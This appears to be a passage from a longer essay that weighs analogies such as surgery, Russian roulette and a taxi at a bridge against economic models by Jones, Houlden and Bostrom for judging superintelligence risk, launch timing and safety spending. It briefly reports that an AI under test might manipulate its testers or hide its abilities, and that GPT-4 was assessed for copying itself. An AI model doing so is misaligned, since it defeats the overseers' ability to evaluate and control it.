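Someone who maximizes expected value treats the uncertain plane as a 10 percent risk and ignores the spread. Someone who dislikes ambiguity gives extra weight to the bad possibility. In the strictest version, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, people judge each option by the least favorable probability they take seriously, here 19 percent.

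Expected value and the strict rule often agree. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, the limit on acceptable risk is 97 percent, and both rules favor launching. Both would also keep a passenger who refuses any risk above 1 percent off the plane. They disagree only when the limit is between 10 and 19 percent. In the version of Bostrom's model with 60 years of life after success and a 3 percent discount, the limit is 15 percent, so expected value favors launching but the strict rule forbids it. Under a milder rule that mixes the two crash rates, a person would refuse to launch only if they put more than about 78 percent of the weight on the higher one.

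Under the strict rule, the most extreme estimate decides everything, which is a serious problem. Answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0 to 100 percent. If every answer counts, one researcher who is certain of doom is enough to rule out a launch. People who use the rule therefore need to decide which estimates to take seriously, and they will argue about that instead. They also have to apply the rule to the world without superintelligence, where nobody knows the odds of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic either.

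The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more limited rule in 2006, while discussing climate change. Under his rule, it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad when three conditions adapted from John Rawls are met. People must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, so that nobody can invoke the rule against an invented disaster.

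If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the probabilities are unreliable, the first of these conditions holds, and their argument gives some support to people who would prepare for the worst. Extinction clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, but Narayanan and Kapoor would probably deny that the threat is realistic enough.

The condition about gains is the hard one to meet. A healthy passenger who stays off the plane meets it, but the heart patient doesn't. With superintelligence, whether it is met depends on the person. Someone who would be content with an ordinary lifespan, and who expects the world to remain fairly safe without superintelligence, can reasonably follow Gardiner's rule. A dying person who wants to live can't be expected to follow it, even if they know no more about the odds than anyone else.

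## Applying the five tests to rival comparisons

People who use an everyday comparison seldom say where it fails, but Häggström names three ways in which releasing a powerful AI model differs from a taxi driver jumping the gap in an opening bridge: nobody knows the odds of catastrophe, the possible good and harm are both far larger, and nobody has asked the people at risk. He argues that all three make an AI company's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. If he is right, his comparison is better than an exact match, because the reasons against the jump apply even more strongly to the release.

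### Do all three differences favor restraint?

The missing permission clearly does. A driver who jumped without asking would be worse than one who asked.

A passenger can often decide without knowing the exact odds. For someone with 40 years left to live, saving five minutes justifies a risk of death of at most about one in four million. That passenger should refuse whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 10 percent, and needs an exact figure only if the risk might be tiny. Häggström thinks the risk from current AI development is well into double digits, and that developers should have to show the risk is small before a release. Hunt and Yampolskiy also place the burden of proof on developers. This requirement is reasonable when people lose little by waiting for the proof.

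The appeal to larger stakes is doubtful. Suppose the taxi held all eight billion people and the jump saved each of them five minutes. Each passenger would face the same bad trade as before, so the number of passengers alone doesn't change the answer for any of them, though it does matter on the impersonal view. A larger gain for each passenger could change the answer. At a 1 percent risk of death, someone with 40 years left should want about five more months of life in return.

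Häggström was writing about GPT-5 shortly before its August 2025 release. His conclusion holds at a 1 percent risk, because nobody expected a better chatbot to give everyone on Earth five extra months. But Bostrom expects superintelligence to add more than 1,300 years to the average life. People who believe that and count only those alive today should see the larger stakes as a reason to jump. To cover superintelligence, the taxi story needs a hospital on the far side of the bridge and a dying passenger in the back seat. That passenger may want the driver to jump even though the two healthy relatives want the driver to stop.

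Häggström also describes a real case that is closer in some ways. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied this and found it very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable." The test went ahead in July 1945. Nobody had asked the rest of the world to accept the risk, and no one would have recovered if the atmosphere had ignited. Scientists now know that it couldn't have. Häggström sees a similarity in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, where OpenAI wrote that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks." The nuclear test is a better match than the taxi, but it is less useful for persuading anyone, because people disagree about whether the physicists were right to go ahead.

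### The procedure

Häggström's method works for any comparison, with two additions: a fixed decision at the start and a corrected story at the end.

1. Decide which decision the comparison is about: whether to build superintelligence at all, when to launch it, or how much to spend on making it safe.
2. Run the comparison through the five tests and write down every mismatch.
3. Ask of each mismatch whether correcting it could change the verdict. Ignore those that couldn't.
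4. Correct the others in the story, one at a time, and ask for the verdict again after each change.

The table covers the first two steps for the five main comparisons.

| Test | Superintelligence | House insurance | Doubtful plane | Russian roulette | Taxi at the bridge | Heart surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | People go on aging and dying, but humanity probably survives | The house has no cover | A missed trip | An ordinary life | Five minutes lost | Death within months |
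| Recovery | None after extinction | The payout buys a new house | None for those aboard | None for the player | None for those in the car | None for the patient |
| Waiting | May lower the risk, if rivals allow it | Leaves the house without cover | Allows a repair | Changes nothing | Removes the danger | May help, but the disease gets worse |
| Who bears the risk | Everyone, mostly unasked | The owner, by choice | Passengers, by choice | The player, by choice | Passengers, whom the driver asks | The patient, who consents |
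| Odds | Unknown | Known from records | Given in the story | Known exactly | Given in the story | Known from records |
| Decision it fits best | | How much to spend on safety | When to launch | Whether to build at all | Whether to release one modest product | When to launch, for people alive now |

Roulette fits the decision to build at all, but only for someone who thinks the danger will never shrink and success would bring little. The plane fits the choice of launch date if engineers can find and fix the fault. But engineers can inspect a plane on the ground, whereas testing an AI means running it. Häggström points out that a model might manipulate its testers or hide its abilities from them.

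### Surgery on eight billion people

A heart patient who will live six months without an operation, or ten years if it succeeds, can accept up to a 95 percent risk of dying in surgery. The corrections below make the patient's situation more like humanity's.

Correcting the baseline makes a large difference only to people who expect modest benefits. If the operation added ten years to the 40 the average person has left, the highest risk worth taking would fall to 20 percent. With Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years after success, it goes back up to 97 percent.

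The next step is to remove the surgeon's record from the analogy. *The Problem* quotes Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and also saying in April 2024 that the existential risk was "more than 50%." The two figures may answer different questions, but a patient who heard both from one surgeon would want a second opinion. A patient who expects 1,400 years should accept the operation at either risk, but one who expects only 60 years has a limit of 33 percent, so they should accept it at 10 percent and refuse it at 50.

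Now suppose a better technique, which may be five years away, would cut the operation's risk from 20 percent today to 5 percent. The table gives life expectancy for people with different amounts of time left, assuming, as Bostrom does, a constant yearly chance of dying.

| Years left without the operation | Life expectancy, operation now | Life expectancy, operation in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,120 | 767 |
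| 20 | 1,120 | 1,040 |
| 40 | 1,120 | 1,178 |
| 60 | 1,120 | 1,228 |

This correction reverses the verdict only for younger people, those with more than about 28 years left, who do better by waiting. Everyone else still does better with the operation now. The reversal also depends on the technique arriving. If five years of research lowered the risk only to 18 percent, the person with 40 years left would lose about 100 years of life expectancy by waiting.

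The old may also be able to wait. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to his book with Soares, Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false choice. He recommends ordinary medical research, AI built for narrow medical tasks, and preserving the brains of the dead until medicine can revive them. Suppose a dying patient could either have the operation now, at a 20 percent risk of death, or be preserved and have it in five years at 5 percent. Preservation would have to work at least 84 percent of the time to be the better choice. If the operation today had a 95 percent risk, preservation would need to work only about 5 percent of the time. Yudkowsky's advice is therefore good for people who agree with him that an early launch would almost certainly kill everyone, but much weaker for those who put the risk at 20 percent. Bostrom answered a similar suggestion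 on LessWrong by saying that today's methods may already preserve enough, but that hardly anyone signs up.

The last correction is that the surgeon can't treat only the volunteers. The operation cures all eight billion people or kills them all, and many have refused it. Most people think a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds. If that principle applies here, the verdict changes even for the dying patients who wanted the operation, because the surgeon can't operate on them without also operating on the people who refused.

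Someone who thinks a majority may decide for the rest could still approve, but only if a majority agreed. Yudkowsky says that, to his knowledge, nobody has asked even the sick and dying whether they would put their families in such danger for a possible cure. If success would bring very long lives, the case for operating now is good for the old, except that even they would have to persuade their neighbors to consent.

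### Roulette with a cure

The ordinary Russian roulette player has nothing to gain, so the first correction is to add a prize. The player now has an illness that leaves them 40 years to live on average if they refuse to play, and an empty chamber cures it. The table gives the life expectancy of someone who plays if the cure brings 1,400 years and if it brings 60.

| Loaded chambers, out of six | Risk of death | If the cure brings 1,400 years | If the cure brings 60 years |
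|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 1,167 | 50 |
| 2 | 33% | 933 | 40 |
| 3 | 50% | 700 | 30 |
| 5 | 83% | 233 | 10 |

In both columns, the prize is large enough to make playing with one loaded chamber worth the risk. With 1,400 years to win, even playing with five is worth it on average. That is about the danger Hunt and Yampolskiy have in mind, though few people would take that gamble. A player who discounts future years at 3 percent should accept at most two loaded chambers, even for the larger prize.

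Some players don't want the prize of a much longer life. One reader of Bostrom's post observed that society gives extreme longevity no priority and mostly treats the wish for it as a neurosis of the super-rich. For someone who wants only an ordinary lifespan, the cure is worthless and even one round is too risky. But if they expect life after success to be twice as good, they should accept up to a 50 percent risk even without any extra years.

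The roulette story still needs the other corrections. The gun has to point at everyone, the cylinder has to be sealed so that nobody can count the rounds, and there has to be a gunsmith who may be able to remove some of them if the player waits. These changes make roulette the same gamble as the corrected operation, so someone who would allow the surgeon to proceed but not the player, or the reverse, is reacting to the scalpel or the gun.

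Bostrom would still disagree with Hunt and Yampolskiy, but about the facts of the story. Hunt and Yampolskiy believe the gunsmith will never remove enough rounds. Bostrom believes that the gunsmith might, that he will work fastest once he has the finished gun in front of him, and that the player is getting sicker in the meantime.

### Why counting matches misleads

A comparison can match superintelligence on more tests than its rival and still be the worse guide. Suppose the taxi has eight billion passengers, the driver asks none of them, and nobody knows the odds. The taxi now matches on recovery, who bears the risk, and the odds, while Bostrom's original heart patient matches only on recovery and the cost of waiting. But the patient is still the better guide for a dying person who cares only about their own survival and expects superintelligence to cure them, because the taxi has the wrong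 baseline and that one mismatch decides the verdict.

The count also depends on how someone divides the tests. "Who bears the risk" could be split into three tests: how many people are in danger, whether they agreed to it, and whether they share the gains. The taxi would then score higher even though the analogy is the same.

Some mismatches, like the known odds in the taxi analogy, hardly matter, and others strengthen the verdict. For example, if it is wrong to endanger passengers who could have refused the ride, it is at least as wrong to endanger people who had no chance to refuse.

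### Do the tests favor one side?

A supporter of building superintelligence could complain that four of the five tests favor caution, because extinction is final, waiting may help, people haven't consented, and nobody knows the odds. Only the baseline test seems to favor building.

The tests can favor either side. In the surgery table, waiting is bad for the old, and unknown odds make no difference to someone who expects 1,400 years of life and only wants to maximize life expectancy. The tests also expose weak comparisons on both sides.

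*Varieties of Doom*, which rejects the charge of playing Russian roulette with humanity, imagines someone in 1900 who gives a 20 percent chance of doom from the greenhouse effect. That person still wouldn't want to ban industrial machines, or even put them all under state control. The example matches AI well on the odds, which nobody knew in 1900, and on consent, since later generations had no say. It fails on recovery, because warming happens over decades, so people can measure it and change course. If the first thousand factories might have killed everyone within a year, far more people would have accepted a ban. The example should therefore persuade only readers who expect AI's dangers to develop slowly.

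On the cautious side, Yudkowsky compares a rushed launch to jumping off a cliff because living at high altitude is uncomfortable. A sensible person would look for another way down. But discomfort is too mild a baseline for people who are dying. If the altitude were killing them, jumping would still be foolish, but only if there were another way down. Yudkowsky therefore has to show that medicine without superintelligence can reach the dying in time, or that preservation works.

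The complaint is partly right, because none of the five tests covers how large the benefit of success would be. This omission favors caution, and both corrected stories needed that information. A fair rule is to add a test only when someone can describe two everyday cases that are alike except for the proposed feature but deserve different verdicts. An operation that would add ten years of life deserves a different verdict from an equally dangerous one that would add a week, so the size of the benefit belongs on the list.

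The actions of rivals belong there too. If a drunk passenger will grab the wheel and jump the bridge unless the driver does it first, the sober driver may have a reason to jump. Häggström describes how AI companies got into a similar position. DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders didn't trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI didn't trust OpenAI. He thinks this explains the race without excusing it, and compares the companies to players who always betray their partners in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. That criticism is fair to companies that haven't tried to agree on a slower pace, but less fair to one that has tried and failed. Even in that case, the passengers would do best to take the keys from everybody.

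A further test would ask whether anything worse than death could happen. Another of Bostrom's readers thought that a near miss could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. Suppose everyone who survived the launch would live for 1,400 years, and each year of servitude was ten times as bad as a good year is good. If the launch carried a 10 percent risk of death, a further 8 percent chance of servitude would make never launching the better choice. Most patients would likewise fear an operation that might kill them less than one that might leave them in agony for decades. Neither Bostrom's original patient nor the ordinary roulette player risks anything worse than death.

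### Signs of a botched judgment

A few mistakes are easy to spot:

- The decision changes partway through. Someone argues from seat belts, which support spending on safety, and ends by demanding a ban. Jan Kulveit expected the opposite mistake with Bostrom's paper: people would quote the surgery metaphor as a reason to speed up, although the paper says it supports no particular policy.
- Every correction helps the same side. In the surgery case, the 1,400 years favored operating and the lack of consent favored refusing. A person whose corrections all point one way has probably stopped looking.
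- The verdict is about what "we" should do, with no mention of how the old and the young differ.
- The rule behind the comparison would forbid ordinary life. Hunt and Yampolskiy write that, with such high stakes, it is "not acceptable to have only probabilistic confidence" that people can control AI. But nobody has more than that about anything. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war.
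- The corrected story is so strange that nobody has a firm opinion about it. People know what they think of roulette, but few have a settled view of a sealed revolver that might cure aging. Anyone who still feels sure of the verdict is probably remembering the original story, or has already started working from the years and the probabilities.

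## Whether direct modelling should replace analogies

Anyone who has corrected the heart operation analogy until the operation cures or kills eight billion people is already doing most of a modeler's work, and might ask whether the analogy is still needed. A modeler has to write down the assumptions, so a critic can change one and recalculate. Nobody can do that with the bare statement that AI is like Russian roulette. Barnett wanted detailed arguments about AI in place of analogies, and models are among the most detailed kinds of argument.

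Two papers by the economist Charles Jones are a good test of this idea. In one, he considers how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth, and in the other, how much they should spend on making AI safer.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone for each year it runs. Society chooses the number of years, *T*. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors enjoy the higher standard of living permanently. If *c*<sub>0</sub> is what the average person consumes today, *g* the growth rate and *δ* the yearly risk, the best *T* is the one that maximizes

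e<sup>−*δT*</sup> · *u*(*c*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*gT*</sup>)

The first factor is the chance of survival. The second, *u*, is utility, which measures how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption, with death counting as zero.

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year, so one can set the utility of life today at 6. The important factor is then how fast this utility rises as people get richer. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility.

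Each year of running the AI makes everyone 10 percent richer but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Running it is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Under log utility, that happens after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold. Society should therefore accept a total extinction risk of about one in three.

Economists use a coefficient of risk aversion to measure how quickly extra consumption loses value. Log utility has a coefficient of 1. With a coefficient of 2, life today is still worth 6, but no amount of wealth can make it worth more than 7. The table shows how this affects the gamble that was best under log utility.

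| | Log utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of life today | 6 | 6 |
| Value after a 55-fold rise in consumption | 10 | 6.98 |
| That value times a 67% chance of survival | 6.7 | 4.7 |

With a coefficient of 2, society should run the AI for only 4.5 years, which makes people 57 percent richer at a 4 percent risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a 2 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should never switch the AI on, even under log utility. Jones says the yearly figures of 1 and 2 percent are "completely made up."

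In a second model, society decides whether to adopt the AI at all, and faces the danger only once, when it adopts it. Without the AI, the economy grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| What a successful AI brings | Almost log utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
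| Infinite wealth at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite wealth and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

The 7.1 percent limit for infinite wealth is low for two reasons. Wealth can raise the value of life only from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of at most one in seven. People would also have become richer without the AI, which halves that limit.

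Longer life is different because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units." A rich person gains little from another dollar but still gains the full benefit of another year of life. Halving the death rate therefore does far more to justify the gamble than infinite wealth. No everyday comparison would have revealed this result, which is the best argument for models in either of Jones's papers.

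### Finding the source of a disagreement

A model also helps to locate the source of a disagreement. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, a launch is worthwhile at any risk below 97 percent, while one of Jones's limits is 4.9 percent. Nearly all of the gap comes from assumptions about how long people would live and how much they care about distant years. Jones's 4.9 percent assumes that AI doesn't lengthen life. If AI halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average, the limit rises to 29 percent. With Bostrom's 1,400 years, it is about 50 percent, and also removing Jones's 1 percent discount on future years raises it to about 93 percent. People debating the surgery and roulette analogies could argue for a long time without identifying these assumptions.

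Jones also tries giving the future more weight. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the limit falls to 3.1 percent for a risk aversion of 2, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91 percent, because rejecting it would deny longer lives to every later generation. That loss is permanent only because the model assumes society must adopt the AI now or never. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until researchers have made the AI safer.

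Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, changes two of Jones's assumptions. Jones's first model allows no growth once the AI is off, but Houlden lets the economy still grow by 2 percent a year. Houlden also spreads the danger over the years the AI runs. With both changes, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15 in a case close to log utility. Society has less reason to risk running the AI when it can get some growth safely.

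Houlden also models a pause before society switches the AI on. Suppose the AI brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, and a six-month pause lowers that risk by 5 or 10 percent. The pause is worthwhile only if utility is close to logarithmic and either the risk reduction is the larger one or the discount rate is low. If society can choose how long to pause and the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best pause in some cases is 5 or even 13 years.

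In August 2025, nine months after publishing these results, Houlden reported an error in the code. It had returned answers that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall, and the corrected version found worthwhile pauses that the original table had missed. This counts in favor of models, because an analogy can't be debugged in the same way. It is also a reason for caution, because the original table looked just as authoritative despite the error.

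### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of national income a year, provided the spending reduces the risk effectively.

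In the full model's main case, the risk is 1 percent, it arrives in ten years, and safety work can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
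|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The danger is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The danger is 2% | 23.2% |
| Safety work can remove at most a fifth of the danger | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as much as people alive now | 29.5% |

Except in the last row, these figures ignore future generations completely.

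Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a danger anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When Jones raised the upper limit on the danger to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs where the best level was zero fell to 13 percent.

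By Jones's approximation, the first dollar of safety spending in the main case yields about $3 of benefit. If the spending were five times less effective, that dollar would yield only 60 cents, and the best amount to spend would be zero. So the result depends heavily on how effective the spending is, which is the input Jones has the least evidence about.

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls the paper "admirably bold" but finds it unclear what the investment would consist of. Lashkari put all AI investment at about 1 percent of US GDP, and safety researchers would have trouble making good use of sixteen times that amount. Lashkari also doubts that one can separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the danger affect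 both.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley get a very different figure from a similar value of life. They list measures the US government could take against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, at a cost of less than $400 billion over ten years. They think these would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points or more. Even at $7 million per life, the benefit to Americans comes to at least $646 billion.

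Only about $10 billion of the spending on Shulman and Thornley's list would go to AI safety and governance, whereas Jones's main case would cost the United States more than $4 trillion a year. The questions differ somewhat, since Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular list of measures is worth funding and Jones asks how much spending would be best. But Shulman and Thornley's method is more useful to a government deciding next year's budget, because it evaluates measures the government could order, while Jones's amount depends on an assumed relation between money and safety.

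### Comparisons inside the models

Jones's paper starts with an analogy to Covid, although it was supposed to do without analogies. Jones at first thought the question about spending was too open-ended for economics, but the pandemic offered a way to approach it. In 2020 the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP, mostly by limiting economic activity, in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of people. Many experts put the danger from AI at least that high, so similar spending might be sensible.

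Jones admits that the comparison has many limitations. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. In an earlier paper, Jones and two colleagues calculated that Americans would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44 percent. The Covid comparison can therefore support a small budget or an enormous one, depending on whether it is based on what people gave up or on what they would have paid according to the model.

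The Covid comparison also has the same limit as the seat belt one. Covid had already arrived, so nobody could choose not to build it. The comparison may help in setting a safety budget, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to launch.

Lashkari asks whether climate change is a better parallel, and puts US spending on preventing it at only about 0.6 to 1.2 percent. Even with a formal model, the two economists have started exchanging rival analogies. Lashkari does explain how the cases differ. The costs of fighting Covid were well defined, and climate trends are more predictable than anything about AI.

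Jones could drop the Covid comparison without changing any result, but the results depend on valuing a life at $10 million. Researchers can't ask people what they would accept in exchange for certain death, so they look at small risks. Shulman and Thornley explain that the studies often concern a risk of about 1 in 10,000. Some researchers ask people directly, and others observe what people pay for bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, or how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If people will pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the implied value of a life is $10 million.

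Jones applies that price to a risk a hundred times as large, which is another argument by analogy. It compares a worker who wants slightly higher wages for a slightly more dangerous job with the possible death of everyone. The price could be too high, because few people have $100,000 to spare, or too low, because the worker's family would survive a workplace accident but not a catastrophe that kills everyone. Shulman and Thornley rely on the same studies but stay closer to them, because their measures lower each American's risk of death by at least 5.5 in 10,000, which isn't far from the risks people face at work.

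Jones also uses judgments about cases to help choose the level of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth. Jones finds this "unappealing," notes that many economists prefer higher values, and concentrates on those. A consistency test with an everyday case uses the same kind of reasoning.

Lashkari, however, cites several studies in which the value people put on their lives rises by only 0.5 to 1 percent when their income rises by 1 percent. In Jones's framework, that implies a coefficient of about 0.3 to 0.8. At those values and a 1 percent yearly risk, the best policy in Jones's first model is never to switch the AI off, even though the chance of survival would eventually fall to almost zero. Few people would accept that. Either the studies don't apply to such large changes in wealth or the model leaves out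 something important, and we can't determine which from the formula.

Examples can be used to dispute even the ceiling on utility. Houlden relays the point that someone with unlimited wealth can live better today than a thousand years ago, because they can buy better medicines and machines. If AI would invent many more of these, the ceiling may be higher than 7, and Jones's low limits for a risk aversion of 2 would have to rise.

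### The same formula with a different loss

If the probability of catastrophe starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's timing formula puts the launch date that is best for people alive today about eight months away.

Now suppose that what matters is whether humanity survives. Let *h* be the chance per year that something other than AI causes extinction, and assume that a successful superintelligence would end that danger. As before, *p*<sub>0</sub> is the catastrophe probability today and *r* is the rate at which it falls. Humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch, so the chance of surviving both is

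e<sup>−*ht*</sup> · (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>)

This is highest at

*t*\* = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*h* + *r*)/*h*]

which is Bostrom's formula with *h* in place of the individual death rate and no deaths after success. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* takes this approach and uses a background danger of 0.1 percent a year as an illustration. With that figure, the best delay is about 29 years.

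| | Launch after 8 months | Launch after 29 years |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability at launch | 19% | 0.9% |
| Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch | 81% | 96% |
| Life expectancy of the average person alive now | 1,120 years | 690 years |

Both columns use the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, but their launch dates are more than 28 years apart because one is based on the deaths of people and the other on the end of humanity. In Bostrom's model, about half the people alive today would die during the longer wait. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should welcome that wait, even though someone who counts only the people alive today should reject it.

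Slow safety progress also has opposite effects in the two versions. If the danger falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch at once in Bostrom's version, but to wait about 79 years in the version for humanity.

The 0.1 percent figure is a guess. Shulman and Thornley quote estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives nuclear war about a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity's long-term prospects within a century and engineered pandemics about 3 percent. Together these risks come to roughly 0.03 percent a year, which makes the best delay 40 years. At 1 percent a year, it would be about 8 years. All these delays are much longer than eight months, so the choice of loss matters more than the exact background danger.

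Calculation can't settle that choice. The objections that may sway someone either way are mostly about particular cases, such as the earlier generations who would have had the same reason to gamble everything on living forever, or the dying patient who can't wait for a safer operation.

### Numbers that people remember

People who hear that the best pause is 1.3 years may take the figure for a measurement, whereas they know that likening AI to a plane that may be unsafe is only a comparison. Houlden warns readers against taking the results literally, and Jones says that the paper on growth doesn't aim at an exact answer. But "8.1 percent of GDP" is easier to quote than a warning, and it doesn't show that the best amount was nothing in a third of the simulations.

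Häggström says that the thought of Bostrom's paper in the hands of policymakers "gives me nightmares," and he holds Bostrom responsible for publishing one half of the analysis and postponing the other. Bostrom defends studying one moral view at a time. He has pointed out that several of his earlier papers worked out only the impersonal view, and asked whether they deserve the same criticism.

Häggström criticized one of those earlier calculations in a 2016 book. By that calculation, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. Häggström worried that politicians might treat it as "a guide to policy worth taking literally." The complaint is therefore consistent, and it applies to one-sided models whatever conclusion they support.

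Bostrom is right that studying one view at a time is legitimate. The two answers, eight months and 29 years, had to be worked out separately before anyone could compare them.

Bostrom's headline comparison with surgery is harder to defend. It opens his abstract with no condition attached, and the moral view behind it appears only in the next sentence. Most people who hear about the paper will remember the comparison without the condition. He could easily have written that superintelligence is like risky surgery *for people who count only those now alive*. He could also have printed the result for humanity beside the result for those now alive, since it takes a single line of algebra.

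### Dividing the work

Models should replace analogies for any question that begins with "how much" or "how long." Thinking about a heart patient can't give anyone a launch date or a safety budget, only a guess at what they could have calculated. Models are also better at showing which facts deserve more research, which are the effectiveness of safety work in Jones's spending paper and the gain in lifespan in the first paper on growth.

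Analogies are still needed before the modeling starts, to decide what the model should include. Bostrom's heart patient reminds us that people also die if the gamble is refused. Jones's first model, in which AI is the only cause of death, would have been better if it had accounted for this. The surgeon who can't treat only the volunteers raises the issue of consent, which neither Jones nor Bostrom includes in the calculations.

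Analogies are needed again after the modelling, to check the result. Jones's log-utility answer amounts to playing Russian roulette with two of six chambers loaded for a 55-fold increase in living standards. Someone who would refuse that has a reason to doubt that log utility describes their preferences. With a risk aversion of 2, the answer is a 4 percent chance of death for a 57 percent increase, which is a much harder choice. An analogy can only check the model's result if it keeps the model's numbers.

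Such a check can also miss things. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's risk is the same, but notes that many people instinctively disagree. A roulette player deciding only for themselves would not notice the difference. Testing that part of the model requires a case involving a whole population, such as a town choosing between a flood that will certainly drown a tenth of its residents and one that has a 10 percent chance of drowning them all.

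If most people prefer the first flood, the modeler can add an extra penalty for losing everyone. To set its size, the modeler would have to present more cases like the flood, varying the number of people drowned until the residents could no longer decide between the cases.
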